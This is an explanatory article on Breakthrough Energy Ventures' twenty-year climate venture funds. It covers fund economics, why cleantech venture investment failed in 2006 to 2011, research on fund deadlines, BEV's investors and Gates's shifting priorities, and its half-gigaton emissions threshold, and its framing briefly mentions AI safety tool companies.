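# Breakthrough Energy Ventures: twenty-year venture capital for climate technology, and whether the model suits AI safety tools

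## How venture funds work and why clean energy fitted them badly

Breakthrough Energy Ventures (BEV) is a venture capital firm that invests in young companies whose technologies could cut greenhouse gas emissions on a very large scale. Bill Gates launched it in December 2016 with about $1 billion from wealthy investors. Its first fund runs for twenty years, about twice the usual term. BEV is the venture arm of Breakthrough Energy, Gates's wider climate organisation, which also runs Catalyst, a program for technologies ready for large commercial projects. Gates also has personal stakes in energy companies, separate from BEV and Catalyst.

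Between 2006 and 2011, ordinary venture funds put some $25 billion into clean energy and lost about half of it. BEV's founders concluded that such funds had too little time and too little technical knowledge, and they gave BEV a twenty-year term in response. There are similar doubts about companies that build AI safety tools, because their markets are uncertain and their payoffs may be distant. These tools test, monitor, explain or secure AI systems to prevent them from causing harm. BEV's record is relevant to whether long-term investment from very rich backers would suit these companies too.

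### How a venture fund makes and loses money

A venture fund is a partnership with a fixed life. Its limited partners, such as pension funds, universities and rich families, commit money but take no part in managing it. The managers, or general partners, call in the money as they find companies to back. A fund usually buys stakes in ten to twenty start-ups during its first five years and spends the next five selling them, according to *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016). It can sell a stake at an exit, when another firm buys the start-up or the start-up lists its shares on a stock market. The managers typically charge 2% of the committed money each year and keep 20% of the profit once the limited partners have their capital back.

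Start-ups raise money in rounds. A seed round raises $1 million or less, the A and B rounds raise about $10 million each, and late rounds can exceed $100 million. Each new round dilutes the earlier shareholders, so an investor from the A round often holds less than 15% by the time of an exit. Investors can also decline to put in more money at each round. If a company has not reached an exit within three to five years of a major round, its backers will probably give up on it.

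Suppose limited partners commit $125 million to a fund. The managers charge $25 million in fees over ten years and invest $10 million in each of ten companies. Six fail and return nothing, three return their $10 million, and the tenth returns $270 million. The fund has collected $300 million on $100 million invested, a multiple of 3. The limited partners first recover their $125 million, and the managers then take a fifth of the remaining $175 million. This leaves the limited partners with $265 million, or about 2.1 times what they paid in. A published multiple may be either the fund's or the limited partners'.

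Without the tenth company, this fund would have returned 30 cents on the dollar. Investors call this pattern, in which a few investments earn most of the return, a power law. Because of it, managers look for companies that might return ten to a hundred times the stake. They turn down sound businesses that might, at best, triple it, because a threefold return on one company cannot cover the losses from six failures.

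Unlike a multiple, the internal rate of return (IRR) accounts for time. It is the yearly growth rate that links what investors paid in to what they got back. For one payment in and one payment out *t* years later, at a multiple *M*, IRR = *M*^(1/*t*) − 1. A multiple of 3 gives an IRR of about 25% if the money returns after five years and about 12% if it returns after ten, so a fund with a longer term needs a higher multiple to reach the same IRR. With many payments, the IRR is the discount rate at which money in and money out have the same present value.

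Until a fund exits its investments, its multiple depends on the managers' estimates of what its holdings are worth. If one company's pilot plant breaks down in the third year, the managers might lower their estimate for that holding from $10 million to $4 million, which is called a write-down. A reduction to zero is called a write-off.

### The boom of 2006 to 2011

In the mid-2000s clean energy looked likely to produce large winners. American petrol prices roughly quadrupled between 1998 and 2008, Congress passed tax credits for wind and solar power in 2005, and several solar manufacturers went public at high valuations. John Doerr, a partner at Kleiner Perkins, the Silicon Valley firm that had backed Google and Amazon early, told a TED audience in 2007 that going green was "bigger than the Internet". Venture investment in the sector rose from $1.75 billion in 2006 to more than $5 billion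 in 2008, then fell to $2 billion by 2013. Funding for new companies fell sooner. Gaddy, writing as Clean Energy Trust's director of technology development, counted nearly 120 companies that raised a first major round in 2008 and fewer than 30 in 2009.

To see how the investors fared, Gaddy and his co-authors used Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, to find clean-energy, software and medical companies that had raised an A round between 2006 and 2011. They followed these companies to the end of 2014. Many deals were private, so they filled gaps in the data by assuming that A-round investors held 12% of a company at exit, that a sale at an undisclosed price returned only what the investors had put in, and that a company with neither an exit nor a new round in three years was worth nothing.

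The three-year rule probably counts against clean energy more than against software, because a company that develops slowly may go longer between rounds and still succeed. Gaddy and colleagues defend the rule by noting that 80% of the companies that repaid their A-round investors had gone no more than three years without funding, though that figure pools all the sectors. Cambridge Associates' *Climate Tech’s Evolution* supports the size of the loss with separate data. In the investment adviser's own database of fund holdings, nearly half of about $25 billion was lost or impaired.

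More than 90% of the clean-energy companies funded after 2007 failed to return the money invested in them. The 2010 group seems to be an exception, with an internal rate of return of 45%, but that is due to one company, Nest Labs, a maker of "smart" thermostats that Google bought for $3.2 billion in 2014. If Nest is counted as a software company, the 2010 figure drops to minus 23%. The ten best clean-energy exits did return 8.6 times the money invested, compared with 11.6 times for software and 4.2 times for medicine. But the medical exits were larger in dollars, so fund managers, who are paid a share of the profit, would still have earned 20% less from clean energy than from medicine.

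The results differed enormously by type of company, as the figures from Gaddy and colleagues show:

| Type of company | Returned per dollar of A-round money | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Energy software | about $3.50 | Nest, Opower |
| Finance and deployment of proven technology | 25 cents | developers of solar farms |
| Other services | 20 cents | efficiency consultants, waste processors |
| New materials, chemicals and processes | about 17 cents | Solyndra, Nanosolar, Miasole |
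| New combinations of existing hardware | 5 cents | Better Place |

Better Place raised nearly $1 billion to build electric cars and a network of charging stations, and went bankrupt. Miasole, once worth $1 billion on paper, made thin-film solar panels from an alternative to silicon but could not match the scale of the conventional manufacturers. According to Reuters' *Insight*, a report on Kleiner Perkins's losses, Doerr lent the company about $2.5 million of his own money to cover its payroll, and a Chinese firm then bought it for $30 million.

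Cheap gas from fracking, a glut of Chinese solar panels and the credit crisis of 2008 all hurt these companies. Gaddy and his co-authors think most would have failed anyway, and they give four reasons for the failure of companies built on new science or engineering. These companies needed longer than the three to five years that venture investors like to wait. They needed hundreds of millions of dollars for factories, often while they were still developing the technology. They sold into commodity markets, where buyers of electricity or fuel care about price, and thin margins left little money for research. Finally, the natural acquirers, utilities and large industrial companies, seldom bought risky start-ups or paid a premium for growth. An investor could therefore spend hundreds of millions of dollars before learning whether a company had any chance, about ten times what it would cost to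 find out in software.

This explanation depends heavily on the lack of acquirers, because medical start-ups are also slow and expensive to develop. A large drug company will often buy a start-up once its drug has passed an important trial, years before the drug goes on sale, so the early investors get their money out. Among medical start-ups, 6% found a buyer on favourable terms, against fewer than 4% in clean energy. This difference supports the explanation, but it is small compared with the large gap in results.

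Shikhar Ghosh and Ramana Nanda of Harvard Business School had already argued, in a paper covered by Global Venturing (2010), that venture funds might need a "radical" reworking to cope with clean technology.

### Time and money, or weak demand?

In *The Role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy*, van den Heuvel and Popp (2022) mainly blame weak demand for the poor fit between clean energy and venture capital, because customers had little reason to pay for cleaner energy while pollution cost nothing. They used a much larger Crunchbase sample of 149,358 American companies founded between 2000 and 2020. They doubt that the trouble was long development and heavy capital needs, which a fund with more time and money could overcome.

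Their argument begins with digital energy companies, which sell things like sensors and battery software. Those that reached an exit had raised about $50 million after the A round, compared with $94 million for other clean-energy companies. If capital needs were the obstacle, the digital companies should have kept doing well. They did at first, as Gaddy and his co-authors had found, but among those that raised an A round after 2014, the share reaching an exit fell to the same low level as the rest of the sector.

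The second test is whether money for clean energy was unusually scarce. If it was, investors could have picked only the best companies, and those should have beaten the rest by a wider margin than in other industries. Among companies founded between 2010 and 2016, those that raised an A round were 36 percentage points more likely to exit than those that did not, in both software and biotechnology. The gap was 12 points in digital energy and 3 in other clean energy, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. Van den Heuvel and Popp conclude that investors were not "leaving money on the table".

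A 2010 Senate election provides direct evidence about demand. In January of that year the Republican Scott Brown unexpectedly won a seat in Massachusetts, which made a national carbon market very unlikely. Clean-energy companies made up 4.9% of the start-ups raising a first A round in the nine months before the election, and 3.7% in the nine months after it. The companies funded just before Brown's victory also did worse later, as one would expect if investors had lowered their standards in the hope of a climate law. However, the sample includes only 34 clean-energy companies, and the effect on their later fundraising is clear in a six-month window but statistically insignificant in a nine-month one.

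The two studies largely agree that clean energy lacked very large winners. Van den Heuvel and Popp found that 1.6% of clean-energy companies with an A round returned at least ten times the money invested, against 2.1% in software and 2.6% in biotechnology. The gap was wider among the very highest returns. The best clean-energy result, Opower, returned 56 times the investment, while 36 digital companies returned over 100 times. A power-law business depends on returns of that size, and a company selling electricity will struggle to produce them because its product is identical to its competitors'.

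The case for demand is persuasive within limits, and it suggests that patience alone will not work. But the companies in the sample were mostly backed by funds with ordinary deadlines, so the data cannot show how the slow ones would have done with twenty years. The sector's record was also not uniformly bad in later years. Cambridge Associates found that climate investments made between 2012 and 2018 lost money about as often as other private investments, although it defines the sector more broadly and its figures stop at the end of 2021, just before technology shares fell sharply.

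### The founding of BEV

Gates announced the Breakthrough Energy Coalition, a group of 28 billionaires, on the opening day of the Paris climate summit in late 2015. Twenty governments pledged at the same summit to double their spending on clean-energy research, and the coalition was to turn the results into companies. Its members promised at least $2 billion, MIT Technology Review reported, and BEV was the first instalment. The fund followed in December 2016, with 21 investors committing more than $1 billion (Krueger, 2016, *BEV to invest $1 billion in clean energy technologies*). They included Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Jack Ma of Alibaba and the former energy trader John Arnold (Korosec, 2016, *Bill Gates Is Heading a $1 Billion Clean Energy Venture Fund*). Doerr and Vinod Khosla, whose firms had been prominent in the first boom, also joined.

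Breakthrough Energy has since explained why it thought a different kind of venture firm was necessary. Few people had both scientific training and start-up experience, so few investors could judge a proposal for fusion power or carbon-free cement. Most funds wanted their money back within a decade, but the technologies could take decades to leave the laboratory, and margins were slim. Clean energy also had no equivalent of clinical trials, which show drug investors in stages whether a product works. Breakthrough Energy therefore concluded that the firm had to be more patient and more technical, and should back only companies with a conceivable path to cutting 500 million tons of emissions a year.

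Much of this matches what Gaddy and his co-authors found. The point about expertise adds another reading of van den Heuvel and Popp's second test. If investors could not tell good science from bad, the companies they funded would do little better than those they passed over, however scarce money was. The diagnosis is weaker on the buyers' side. It offers no remedy for the lack of acquirers, and a venture firm can do little about customers who will not pay extra for a clean product.

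Doerr joined BEV after the losses of the first boom. Around the end of 2012, Kleiner Perkins listed 38 "greentech" investments. Reuters found that one of these companies (Miasole) had been sold and three had gone public, all trading far below their opening prices. In *John Doerr On Why He Joined Bill Gates’ Billion Dollar Energy Fund* (Korosec, 2016), Doerr said he had learned that the work was hard and took a long-term point of view. He contrasted BEV's twenty years with ordinary partnerships, which invest actively for four years and last ten. He stressed that new energy technology has to reach a large scale and that this always requires partners. He also expected some investments to fail, since a fund with no failures was probably taking too little risk.

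Doerr's own portfolio later gave him some support. In December 2021 he told Barry Ritholtz, in *Transcript* (2021), that Kleiner Perkins had invested about $1 billion in some 70 climate ventures. Most had failed, he said, and nearly all the money had seemed lost, but the holdings were now worth some $3 billion because the firm had stood by its companies. That is three times the investment, though the figure is Doerr's own and dates from a high point in the market. If the average dollar had been invested for twelve years, the return would be just under 10% a year before fees.

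The founders disagreed about what was in short supply. Doerr told Korosec that ideas were abundant and funding scarce. Gates was less sure that there would be enough good companies to back, and told MIT Technology Review, "I wish just writing a bigger check was the solution." Gaddy had given a similar warning in July 2016, five months before the launch. He wrote for Clean Energy Trust that patient capital could not simply replace venture money, because these companies also needed laboratories, manufacturing expertise and chances to show cautious buyers their products. He estimated that developing a breakthrough material takes 20 to 30 years, longer than even BEV's fund allows for most of its investments.

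## The twenty-year term and the investors who accept it

An ordinary ten-year venture fund that opened in December 2016, when BEV launched, would end in December 2026. Its managers would then have to sell whatever they still held or ask the limited partners for more time. BEV's first fund can continue until about 2036, and many of its companies will probably need those years. In Breakthrough Energy's *Investor Update* (2026), BEV's managing partner Rodi Guidero writes that companies have moved "from concept to construction" and that founders are designing first-of-a-kind plants, the first commercial-scale plants to use a new technology. Anyone buying these companies today would have to guess whether the plants will work.

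The ten-year norm is older than most of the venture industry. The first venture partnership, formed in 1958, copied the fixed term of partnerships that developed property or explored for oil, according to *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms* (Barrot, 2014). Contracts usually allow up to three extra years, one at a time, if the limited partners agree. The 24 fund prospectuses Barrot collected allowed two extra years on average. After that, limited partners tend to stop paying the management fee or demand a lower one. The norm has changed little. The law firm Proskauer's *Fundraising Terms and Trends in North American Buyout Funds* (2026) reports that 82% of the funds in its sample start with a ten-year term, though buyout funds purchase mature companies and are only a rough guide to venture capital.

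### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a fund buys a stake in its second year and sells it at the very end of its life. A ten-year fund will have held the stake for eight years and a twenty-year fund for eighteen. The IRR formula then gives these results:

| | After 8 years | After 18 years |
|---|---|---|
| IRR on a tenfold gain | 33% | 13.6% |
| IRR on a threefold gain | 14.7% | 6.3% |
| Multiple needed for an IRR of 20% | 4.3 | 26.6 |
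| Multiple from earning 7% a year elsewhere | 1.7 | 3.4 |

To earn 20% a year, the twenty-year fund needs a multiple about six times as high as a ten-year fund does. Few of the clean-energy companies in van den Heuvel and Popp's sample came close to a multiple of 26.6. A fund's overall IRR will be lower than the IRR on its winners, because the fund also loses money on its failures.

Some investors don't need 20% a year. Someone who could otherwise earn 7% a year in the stock market would have 3.4 times their money after eighteen years, so they would still be pleased with a tenfold gain but not with a threefold one. A threefold gain would be a good result for many ordinary funds.

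Whether a fund should use its extra years depends on the price it could get by selling earlier. Suppose a stake cost $10 million and will be worth $100 million after eighteen years. If a buyer offers $40 million in year eight, selling gives an IRR of 18.9% and waiting gives 13.6%. The stake would grow by only 9.6% a year during the ten additional years, so an investor who could earn more elsewhere should sell. If instead the company's first plant is unfinished in year eight and nobody will pay more than $10 million, a fund that has to sell only gets its money back, while one that can wait earns about 26% a year over the next ten years. A long term is therefore most valuable when a shorter one would force the fund to sell for far less than the company will later be worth.

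A longer term costs investors more in fees. If limited partners commit $1 billion and pay a constant 2% of it every year, fees take $200 million over ten years and $400 million over twenty. That leaves $800 million to invest in the ten-year fund and $600 million in the twenty-year fund. If the managers also keep 20% of the profit, either fund must collect $2.25 billion to double the limited partners' money. That is 2.8 times what the ten-year fund invested and 3.75 times what the twenty-year fund invested. A twenty-year fund can reduce this cost by lowering its fee in later years. If the fee fell to 1% after the tenth year, fees would total 30% of commitments.

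BEV does not appear to have published its management fee or the managers' share of the profit, so outsiders cannot work out how much the twenty-year term will cost its investors. The cost is probably high, because the firm depends on specialists. In a March 2023 presentation, Breakthrough Energy said the BEV team had 32 people, more than half of whom held doctorates or had run start-ups.

### How a deadline changes what funds back

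In theory, a fund's deadline should not affect which companies it chooses. If a company needs fifteen years and the fund has only ten, the managers can sell the stake in year ten at a fair price. This applies a classic result by the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller, who showed that in a frictionless market an investor need not match the life of an asset to the life of the money that pays for it.

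Barrot, a finance researcher at MIT, argues that this breaks down for young companies because buyers know much less about them than the existing investors do. The gap narrows as a company files patents, finishes products and finds customers. A fund that must sell before then will get a poor price, so its managers have a reason to avoid very young companies. Barrot cites earlier work by Ronald Masulis and Rajarishi Nahata, who found that funds close to the end of their lives sell companies more cheaply.

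To test the idea, Barrot used a commercial database of venture deals covering 3,435 North American funds raised between 1980 and 2010. These funds made 46,673 first investments in 19,607 companies. Nearly all had the same ten-year life, so he compared deals by the fund's age at the time rather than comparing short funds with long ones. A fund in its second year has about eight years left to sell its investments, while one in its seventh has about three. This let him see whether the same fund chose different companies as its deadline approached.

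Older funds did invest in more mature companies. Companies backed by funds more than three years old were on average 3.5 years older than those backed by newer funds, and had already raised half a round more. They were also 9 percentage points less likely to be at the seed or early stage. These raw differences could have other causes, such as booms in which many funds and start-ups appear together, so Barrot compared each fund with itself over time and controlled for the year of the deal and the fund's past performance. A one-standard-deviation increase in fund age was still associated with companies that were 8 to 16% more mature, a modest but consistent effect.

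Barrot also used patents to measure how much new technology the companies were developing. In a smaller sample of 4,230 companies, he counted the patents they applied for in the three years before and the five years after an investment. Companies chosen by funds with more time left increased their patenting by 17 to 25% more for each standard deviation of fund age. Other inventors also cited their patents more often, so these companies were probably not just filing more trivial ones. Barrot points out that the funds may not have caused the increase, since they may have picked companies at an age when patenting grows fastest.

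Barrot's most useful check was on two kinds of investor without deadlines: corporate venture arms and "evergreen" funds, which put the proceeds of their sales into new investments and have no fixed end date. These investors did not shift towards mature companies as they aged, which makes it harder to argue that all venture investors become more cautious with time. However, corporate investors often have strategic aims, so they differ from ordinary funds in more than their deadlines. The later version of *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms*, published in a journal in 2017, has the same central finding.

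The effect was weaker when technology shares had been rising strongly, presumably because funds could then sell young companies quickly. It was stronger among experienced firms, which tend to run several funds at once. Such a firm can put a young company into its newest fund and an older one into a fund near the end of its term. A firm that raises a new ten-year fund every few years can always back early science from a fund with most of a decade left, which limits what BEV can gain from a twenty-year term.

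However, none of those funds can hold a company for fifteen years. The constraint is therefore greatest in industries where nearly every company is slow. This is consistent with Barrot's finding that in industries where companies take longer to get from founding to an exit, they are older when they receive their first venture money. WIPO (2020), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, also reports that the ten-year limit makes venture investors less likely to back energy production, energy storage, advanced materials and robotics. In a 2011 survey by the National Venture Capital Association, which Barrot cites, close to 40% of venture firms had shifted money away from companies working on treatments for major diseases because American regulators took so long to approve them.

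This evidence supports BEV's founders only in their view that a fund with more time will probably back younger companies with less developed technology. It does not establish that the fund will make more money by doing so. Almost all of Barrot's funds had ten-year lives, so applying his results to a twenty-year fund requires extrapolation. Investors wrote off 64% of the investments in his sample. Companies at the seed or early stage took 36% longer to sell than later-stage ones and needed about 25% more rounds of funding after the first investment. A fund that invests early therefore needs money in reserve as well as a long term, or each new round will dilute its stake.

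### Discipline without a near deadline

Limited partners have little control over their money once they commit it. Without a deadline, managers could hold weak companies for years, collect fees and put off admitting a loss. A sale produces a price that the managers did not choose. Barrot describes the ten-year life as a compromise that gives managers enough time to invest without trapping limited partners. On this view, doubling the term doubles the time that managers' mistakes can go unnoticed.

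Barrot found some evidence that investors succeed more often as a fund's deadline approaches. The chance that an investment ended in a sale or a stock market listing rose by 2.4 percentage points for each standard deviation of fund age, though only among experienced investors. But they seem to have achieved this by choosing companies that were easier to sell. The deadline also kept them away from the young companies that BEV exists to back.

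BEV has other sources of discipline. Its managers can refuse to join a company's next round, as any venture investor can. They also had to go back to investors for a second fund, which closed in 2021, and a third, which they began raising in 2023. An investor who disliked the first fund's progress could have declined. But a young fund has few exits to show, so new investors must rely largely on the managers' own valuations or on prices set in later funding rounds.

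Breakthrough Energy (2023) gives a different answer, that climate investors race against a "real climate deadline" instead of an artificial financial one. That deadline may well motivate the staff, but limited partners cannot enforce it. It is also hard to reconcile with the case for patience, because greenhouse gases accumulate. A technology that first reaches the market in 2036 will have cut no emissions before then, while a less ambitious product on sale in 2026 could have been cutting them for ten years. BEV's long wait makes sense for the climate only if the slow technologies eventually cut far more emissions than the quick ones, or cut emissions that nothing else can.

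Funds can also get past a ten-year limit without a twenty-year term. Proskauer reports that buyout funds increasingly use simpler extensions and continuation funds, which are new vehicles that buy holdings from an old fund so that the same managers can keep them. A continuation fund restores some of the discipline of a fixed term, because someone has to set a price for the holdings and the limited partners can usually choose to take cash or stay invested. It works less well for a company halfway through building its first plant, since the new investors face the same uncertainty that makes an ordinary sale difficult. BEV's investors accepted the wait at the outset, so its managers do not have to negotiate for more time when a company is at that stage.

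### BEV's funds and their terms

BEV has raised money several times, and the twenty-year term is much better documented for the first fund than for the later ones.

| Fund | Timing | Size | What is public about the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEV I | launched December 2016 | about $1 billion | twenty years |
| BEV Europe | launched 2019 | €100 million | no term announced |
| BEV II | closed 2021 | $1.25 billion | covered by the firm's general description of a 20-year horizon |
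| BEV Select Fund I | launched January 2023 | no total announced | no term announced |
| BEV III | launched July 2023 | $839.4 million by July 2024 | no term announced |

BEV and the European Investment Bank, the European Union's lending arm, each provided half of the money for BEV Europe, New Private Markets reported. The fund is small and had a public backer from the start.

BEV III took longer to raise. When fundraising began, Axios' *Breakthrough Energy Ventures is raising its third fund* (2023) noted that climate start-ups were finding it harder to raise money. Gates told the Financial Times that October that the fund would be about the same size as the first two, a little over $1 billion. A year after the launch, BEV disclosed in a US securities filing that it had raised $839,368,421, according to Utility Dive (2024). Axios (2024) reported the same total. BEV was still raising money,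 and a spokesperson declined to give the fund's final size. PitchBook, which tracks private investments, still estimated that it was on course to be the largest climate fund raised so far that year.

The first, second and third funds total about $3.1 billion. Breakthrough Energy reported over $3.5 billion in committed capital at the time. The smaller funds may account for much of the gap, but it is unclear exactly what the larger figure includes.

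Breakthrough Energy's March 2023 presentation said that BEV had a "20-year investment horizon" and, on the same page, more than $2 billion in three funds. BEV II had closed by then, so it probably has a long term too, but a horizon is a statement of intent and may differ from a fund's legal life. The evidence for BEV III is weaker. Axios reported in 2023 that the firm would keep its investing thesis, and a BEV spokesperson told Utility Dive in 2024 that the third fund's focus would resemble that of the first two. Both reports concern what the fund would buy, not how long it would last. New Private Markets said that no outsider knew whether BEV III followed the same principles on risk and return.

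In his 2026 letter, Guidero refers to "patient capital" and "long time horizons" but does not give a number of years. It is safe to describe BEV I as a twenty-year fund and reasonable to assume the same of BEV II, but BEV III could have a shorter term.

### From wealthy individuals to institutions

The first fund's investors could accept a twenty-year term because they were unlikely to need the money. About 20 investors committed $1 billion, an average of about $50 million each. Someone with a $10 billion fortune could lose that much, 0.5% of the total, without it changing their life. A pension fund, by contrast, has to pay its members every month, and its staff may have to explain weak interim returns to a board long before anyone can tell whether a twenty-year fund has succeeded. In 2016, Gates presented this difference as a strength, writing that the group was "willing to wait a longer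 time for returns than other funds" and had a higher tolerance for technical risk.

Breakthrough Energy's website lists 34 individuals and couples as BEV investors. Many made their money in technology or finance, including Jeff Bezos, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and Ray Dalio of the hedge fund Bridgewater. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who founded the philanthropic organisation Good Ventures, are also on the list. Some others run companies that could buy what BEV's start-ups make. Aditya Mittal heads the steelmaker ArcelorMittal, and Mukesh Ambani runs Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate with large energy businesses. Such investors might help with the shortage of customers and acquirers that hurt earlier clean-energy funds, though investing in BEV does not commit their companies to buy anything.

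By March 2023, BEV had more than 25 investors, including one government investment fund. Guidero's letter gives the 2026 figure as more than 75, including unnamed "leading institutions". He treats their arrival as a sign of confidence, which is fair, since institutions usually examine a fund's record closely before they commit. Their arrival also means that BEV now answers to investors whose needs differ from its founders'. Good Ventures and a pension fund may both accept a long wait, but the pension fund is less likely to accept a low return in exchange for cutting emissions.

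Guidero now describes BEV's aim as backing leading companies in "foundational industries to deliver venture-scale returns", but he gives no target. If BEV means a multiple, say three times the money invested, it can wait eighteen years and still succeed. If it means an IRR close to 20%, waiting that long would require gains that clean-energy companies have almost never produced. The institutions will presumably look at both measures, and being judged on IRR would push BEV to sell its stakes earlier.

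The letter also differs in tone from BEV's earlier descriptions of its work. In 2023 BEV said its mission was to lead the world to net-zero emissions and avoid the worst effects of climate change. In the 2026 letter Guidero describes cement, steel, fertiliser and electricity as markets worth trillions of dollars, and does not use the words "climate" or "emissions". He mentions the cost of decarbonisation and insists that the companies must eliminate the green premium, the extra cost of a clean product over a polluting one. He also tells investors that BEV's focus areas "guide us, but they do not confine us" and that it may enter neighbouring fields where it sees a route to competitive costs.

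This could be mainly a change of vocabulary. Breakthrough Energy has long argued that clean products will spread only if they are cheap, and it would naturally emphasize profit when writing to investors. With the American government hostile to climate policy, it also has obvious reasons to talk about industry instead. But the new wording gives the managers more freedom, and an investor who joined to cut emissions would have reason to ask how they will use it.

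Guidero writes in the letter that BEV has invested in more than 130 companies, which have gone on to raise about ten dollars for every dollar BEV put in. This is good evidence that BEV's companies attract other investors, which matters a great deal when a company needs many rounds of funding. The ten dollars are not a return, though, because they went into the companies to pay for staff and factories, and BEV's investors have received none of them. New shares also dilute BEV's stake unless BEV also invests in the new round.

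### Dependence on Gates

Bill Gates, who founded BEV and the wider organisation and remains its public face, is one of many investors in BEV. New Private Markets reported that he was BEV's main backer through the Gates Foundation, but Gates describes the money as his own. In his October 2025 memo, *Three tough truths about climate* (Gates, 2025), he wrote that he was putting more of his own money into clean technology and would give any profits to the foundation. BEV does not appear to have disclosed how much of each fund is his.

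Gates's ability to change direction became clear in March 2025, when Breakthrough Energy closed its American and European policy teams and cut the staff who worked with other climate groups. GeekWire's *Bill Gates’ Breakthrough Energy cuts climate policy team and partnership support* reported that dozens of people lost their jobs. The American team was among the largest and most expensive parts of the organisation. According to a New York Times report carried by the Lewiston Tribune (2025), people familiar with Gates's thinking said he had concluded that the team was unlikely to achieve much in Washington while Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress. A spokesperson replied that Gates "remains as committed as ever" to clean-energy innovation.

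The cuts did not affect the investment side, according to *Bill Gates’ Climate Group Lays Off US and Europe Policy Teams*, a Bloomberg report published by Energy Connects. Cipher News, a small climate publication that Breakthrough Energy had funded, had to look for other backers. Losing the policy teams may still hurt BEV's companies, because policy work was one of the few ways Gates's organisation could try to increase demand for clean energy, by pressing governments to make clean products cheaper or polluting ones more expensive.

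Gates appears to hold a similar view of what markets can do. In January 2026 he wrote that "market forces do not properly incentivize" technologies to cut emissions and that policies in rich countries were still critical, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gates Warns ‘Market Forces’ Not Enough to Address Climate Change* (2026). This view is consistent with closing the American team if one believes that lobbying had become hopeless for the time being. Closing the team is harder to reconcile with a twenty-year outlook, since American governments change every few years and a policy team takes time to rebuild. The belief that American lobbying was hopeless also does not explain the closure of the European team.

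The October 2025 memo drew a much stronger reaction. Gates addressed it to the delegates at COP30, the United Nations climate summit in Brazil. He argued that climate change is serious but will not end humanity, and that a "doomsday" outlook had drawn money towards short-term emissions goals. He wrote that governments should judge climate spending by how much it improves lives, particularly in poor countries, where disease and poverty do more harm than warming. Worland (2025) noted in Time that readers saw the memo and the policy cuts together as a dramatic pivot.

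The memo changed less for BEV than the headlines suggested. One of Gates's two priorities was to drive the green premium to zero, which is the purpose of BEV's investments, and he urged other investors to fund the same kind of company. He still considered clean-energy innovation good value because it would make energy cheap and eventually reduce emissions, but its place in his priorities had changed. Gates wrote that vaccines save more lives per dollar than anything else, and that every climate effort should face the same sort of comparison. A donor who applies that test might eventually decide to put the next billion elsewhere.

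Gates has since said the opposite about his own plans. Two weeks later, in a newsletter from Breakthrough Energy (2025), he announced that the investment platform was expanding and that he was putting "billions of my own money" into it. After meeting BEV's investors in Houston in spring 2026, he wrote in Breakthrough Energy's *Breaking Through* that he was as committed as ever to "investing for the long haul". Between the two notes, Breakthrough Energy stopped making new investments from Catalyst, its separate program for large projects (Bloomberg Government, *Bill Gates’ Catalyst Fund Halts New Investment, Lays Off Workers*, 2026). General assurances about clean energy have therefore been a poor guide to whether any particular part of the organisation would survive.

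BEV's existing funds are better protected than Catalyst or the policy teams were. Limited partners sign contracts to supply the money they have committed, so Gates cannot simply withdraw from BEV I because his priorities have changed. But the contracts do not cover money from a later fund or help from another part of Breakthrough Energy. A company that BEV backed in 2018 may need either, and is at risk because both depend on decisions Gates has yet to make. The growth from 20 investors to more than 75 should reduce this risk, provided the newcomers would stay without him.

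Gates has also set himself a time limit. In 2025 he announced that he would give away virtually all his wealth within 20 years. If BEV III does have a twenty-year term, it will end only shortly before that deadline, and a BEV IV with the same term would probably end after it.

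## Choosing companies by the emissions they could cut

BEV's managers choose companies using a half-gigaton threshold. A company needs a conceivable path to cutting greenhouse gas emissions by half a gigaton (500 million tons) a year. That is about 1% of the world's yearly emissions, which BEV rounds to 50 gigatons. Gates uses 51 billion tons in *An Excerpt From How to Avoid a Climate Disaster*, but the percentage is nearly the same.

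BEV set its threshold this high because it thinks the world has little time to act. Breakthrough Energy argues that it makes no sense to back a company that would cut emissions only slightly, even if its technology is certain to work. Jonah Goldman, then a managing director at Breakthrough Energy, summed up the threshold as "only big stuff" in *Inside the ambitious venture Bill Gates built to beat climate change* (Leaf, 2021).

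In March 2023 Breakthrough Energy divided the 50 gigatons among five sectors that BEV invests in. The last two columns convert its percentages into tons and show half a gigaton as a share of each sector's emissions.

| Sector | Share of world emissions | Gigatons a year | Half a gigaton as a share of the sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing (steel, cement, chemicals) | 31% | 15.5 | 3% |
| Electricity (generation, storage, transmission) | 27% | 13.5 | 4% |
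| Agriculture (fertiliser, livestock) | 19% | 9.5 | 5% |
| Transport (electrification, aviation, long haul) | 16% | 8.0 | 6% |
| Buildings (efficiency, materials) | 7% | 3.5 | 14% |

The threshold is therefore much harder to meet in buildings than in manufacturing. A company with a new building material would have to eliminate a seventh of the sector's emissions, unless it could also count savings in another sector, such as the electricity its customers no longer use.

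### How the calculation works

The basic sum has three inputs:

yearly cut = yearly market volume × share won × emissions avoided per unit

Take cement. The world makes about 4.1 gigatons of it a year, and each ton releases roughly 0.6 tons of carbon dioxide. Suppose one start-up has a process that avoids 90% of this, or 0.54 tons of carbon dioxide per ton of cement, and another has a process that avoids 30%. Their yearly cuts would depend on the share of the world market each one won:

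| Share of the world market | Cut with the 90% process | Cut with the 30% process |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 gigatons | 0.07 gigatons |
| 20% | 0.44 gigatons | 0.15 gigatons |
| 25% | 0.55 gigatons | 0.18 gigatons |
| 100% | 2.21 gigatons | 0.74 gigatons |

The 90% process needs 22.6% of the market to pass the test, so it fails if an analyst assumes a fifth and passes if the analyst assumes a quarter. That share is about 930 million tons of cement a year, which would take more than 900 plants producing a million tons each. Engineers can measure emissions per ton at a pilot plant, but the market share decades from now has to be assumed, and an analyst who likes the company can get it over the threshold by raising the assumed share a few points.

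"Conceivable" seems to be a generous standard, judging by BEV's investment in CarbonCure. The Canadian company injects captured carbon dioxide into fresh concrete, and Leaf reports that this lowers emissions by 10 to 30%. At a 20% reduction, CarbonCure would fall just short of half a gigaton even if every producer in the world used its method. At 30%, it would need about two-thirds of the market. BEV may have expected the technology to improve, or to work in combination with others, an approach Leaf mentions.

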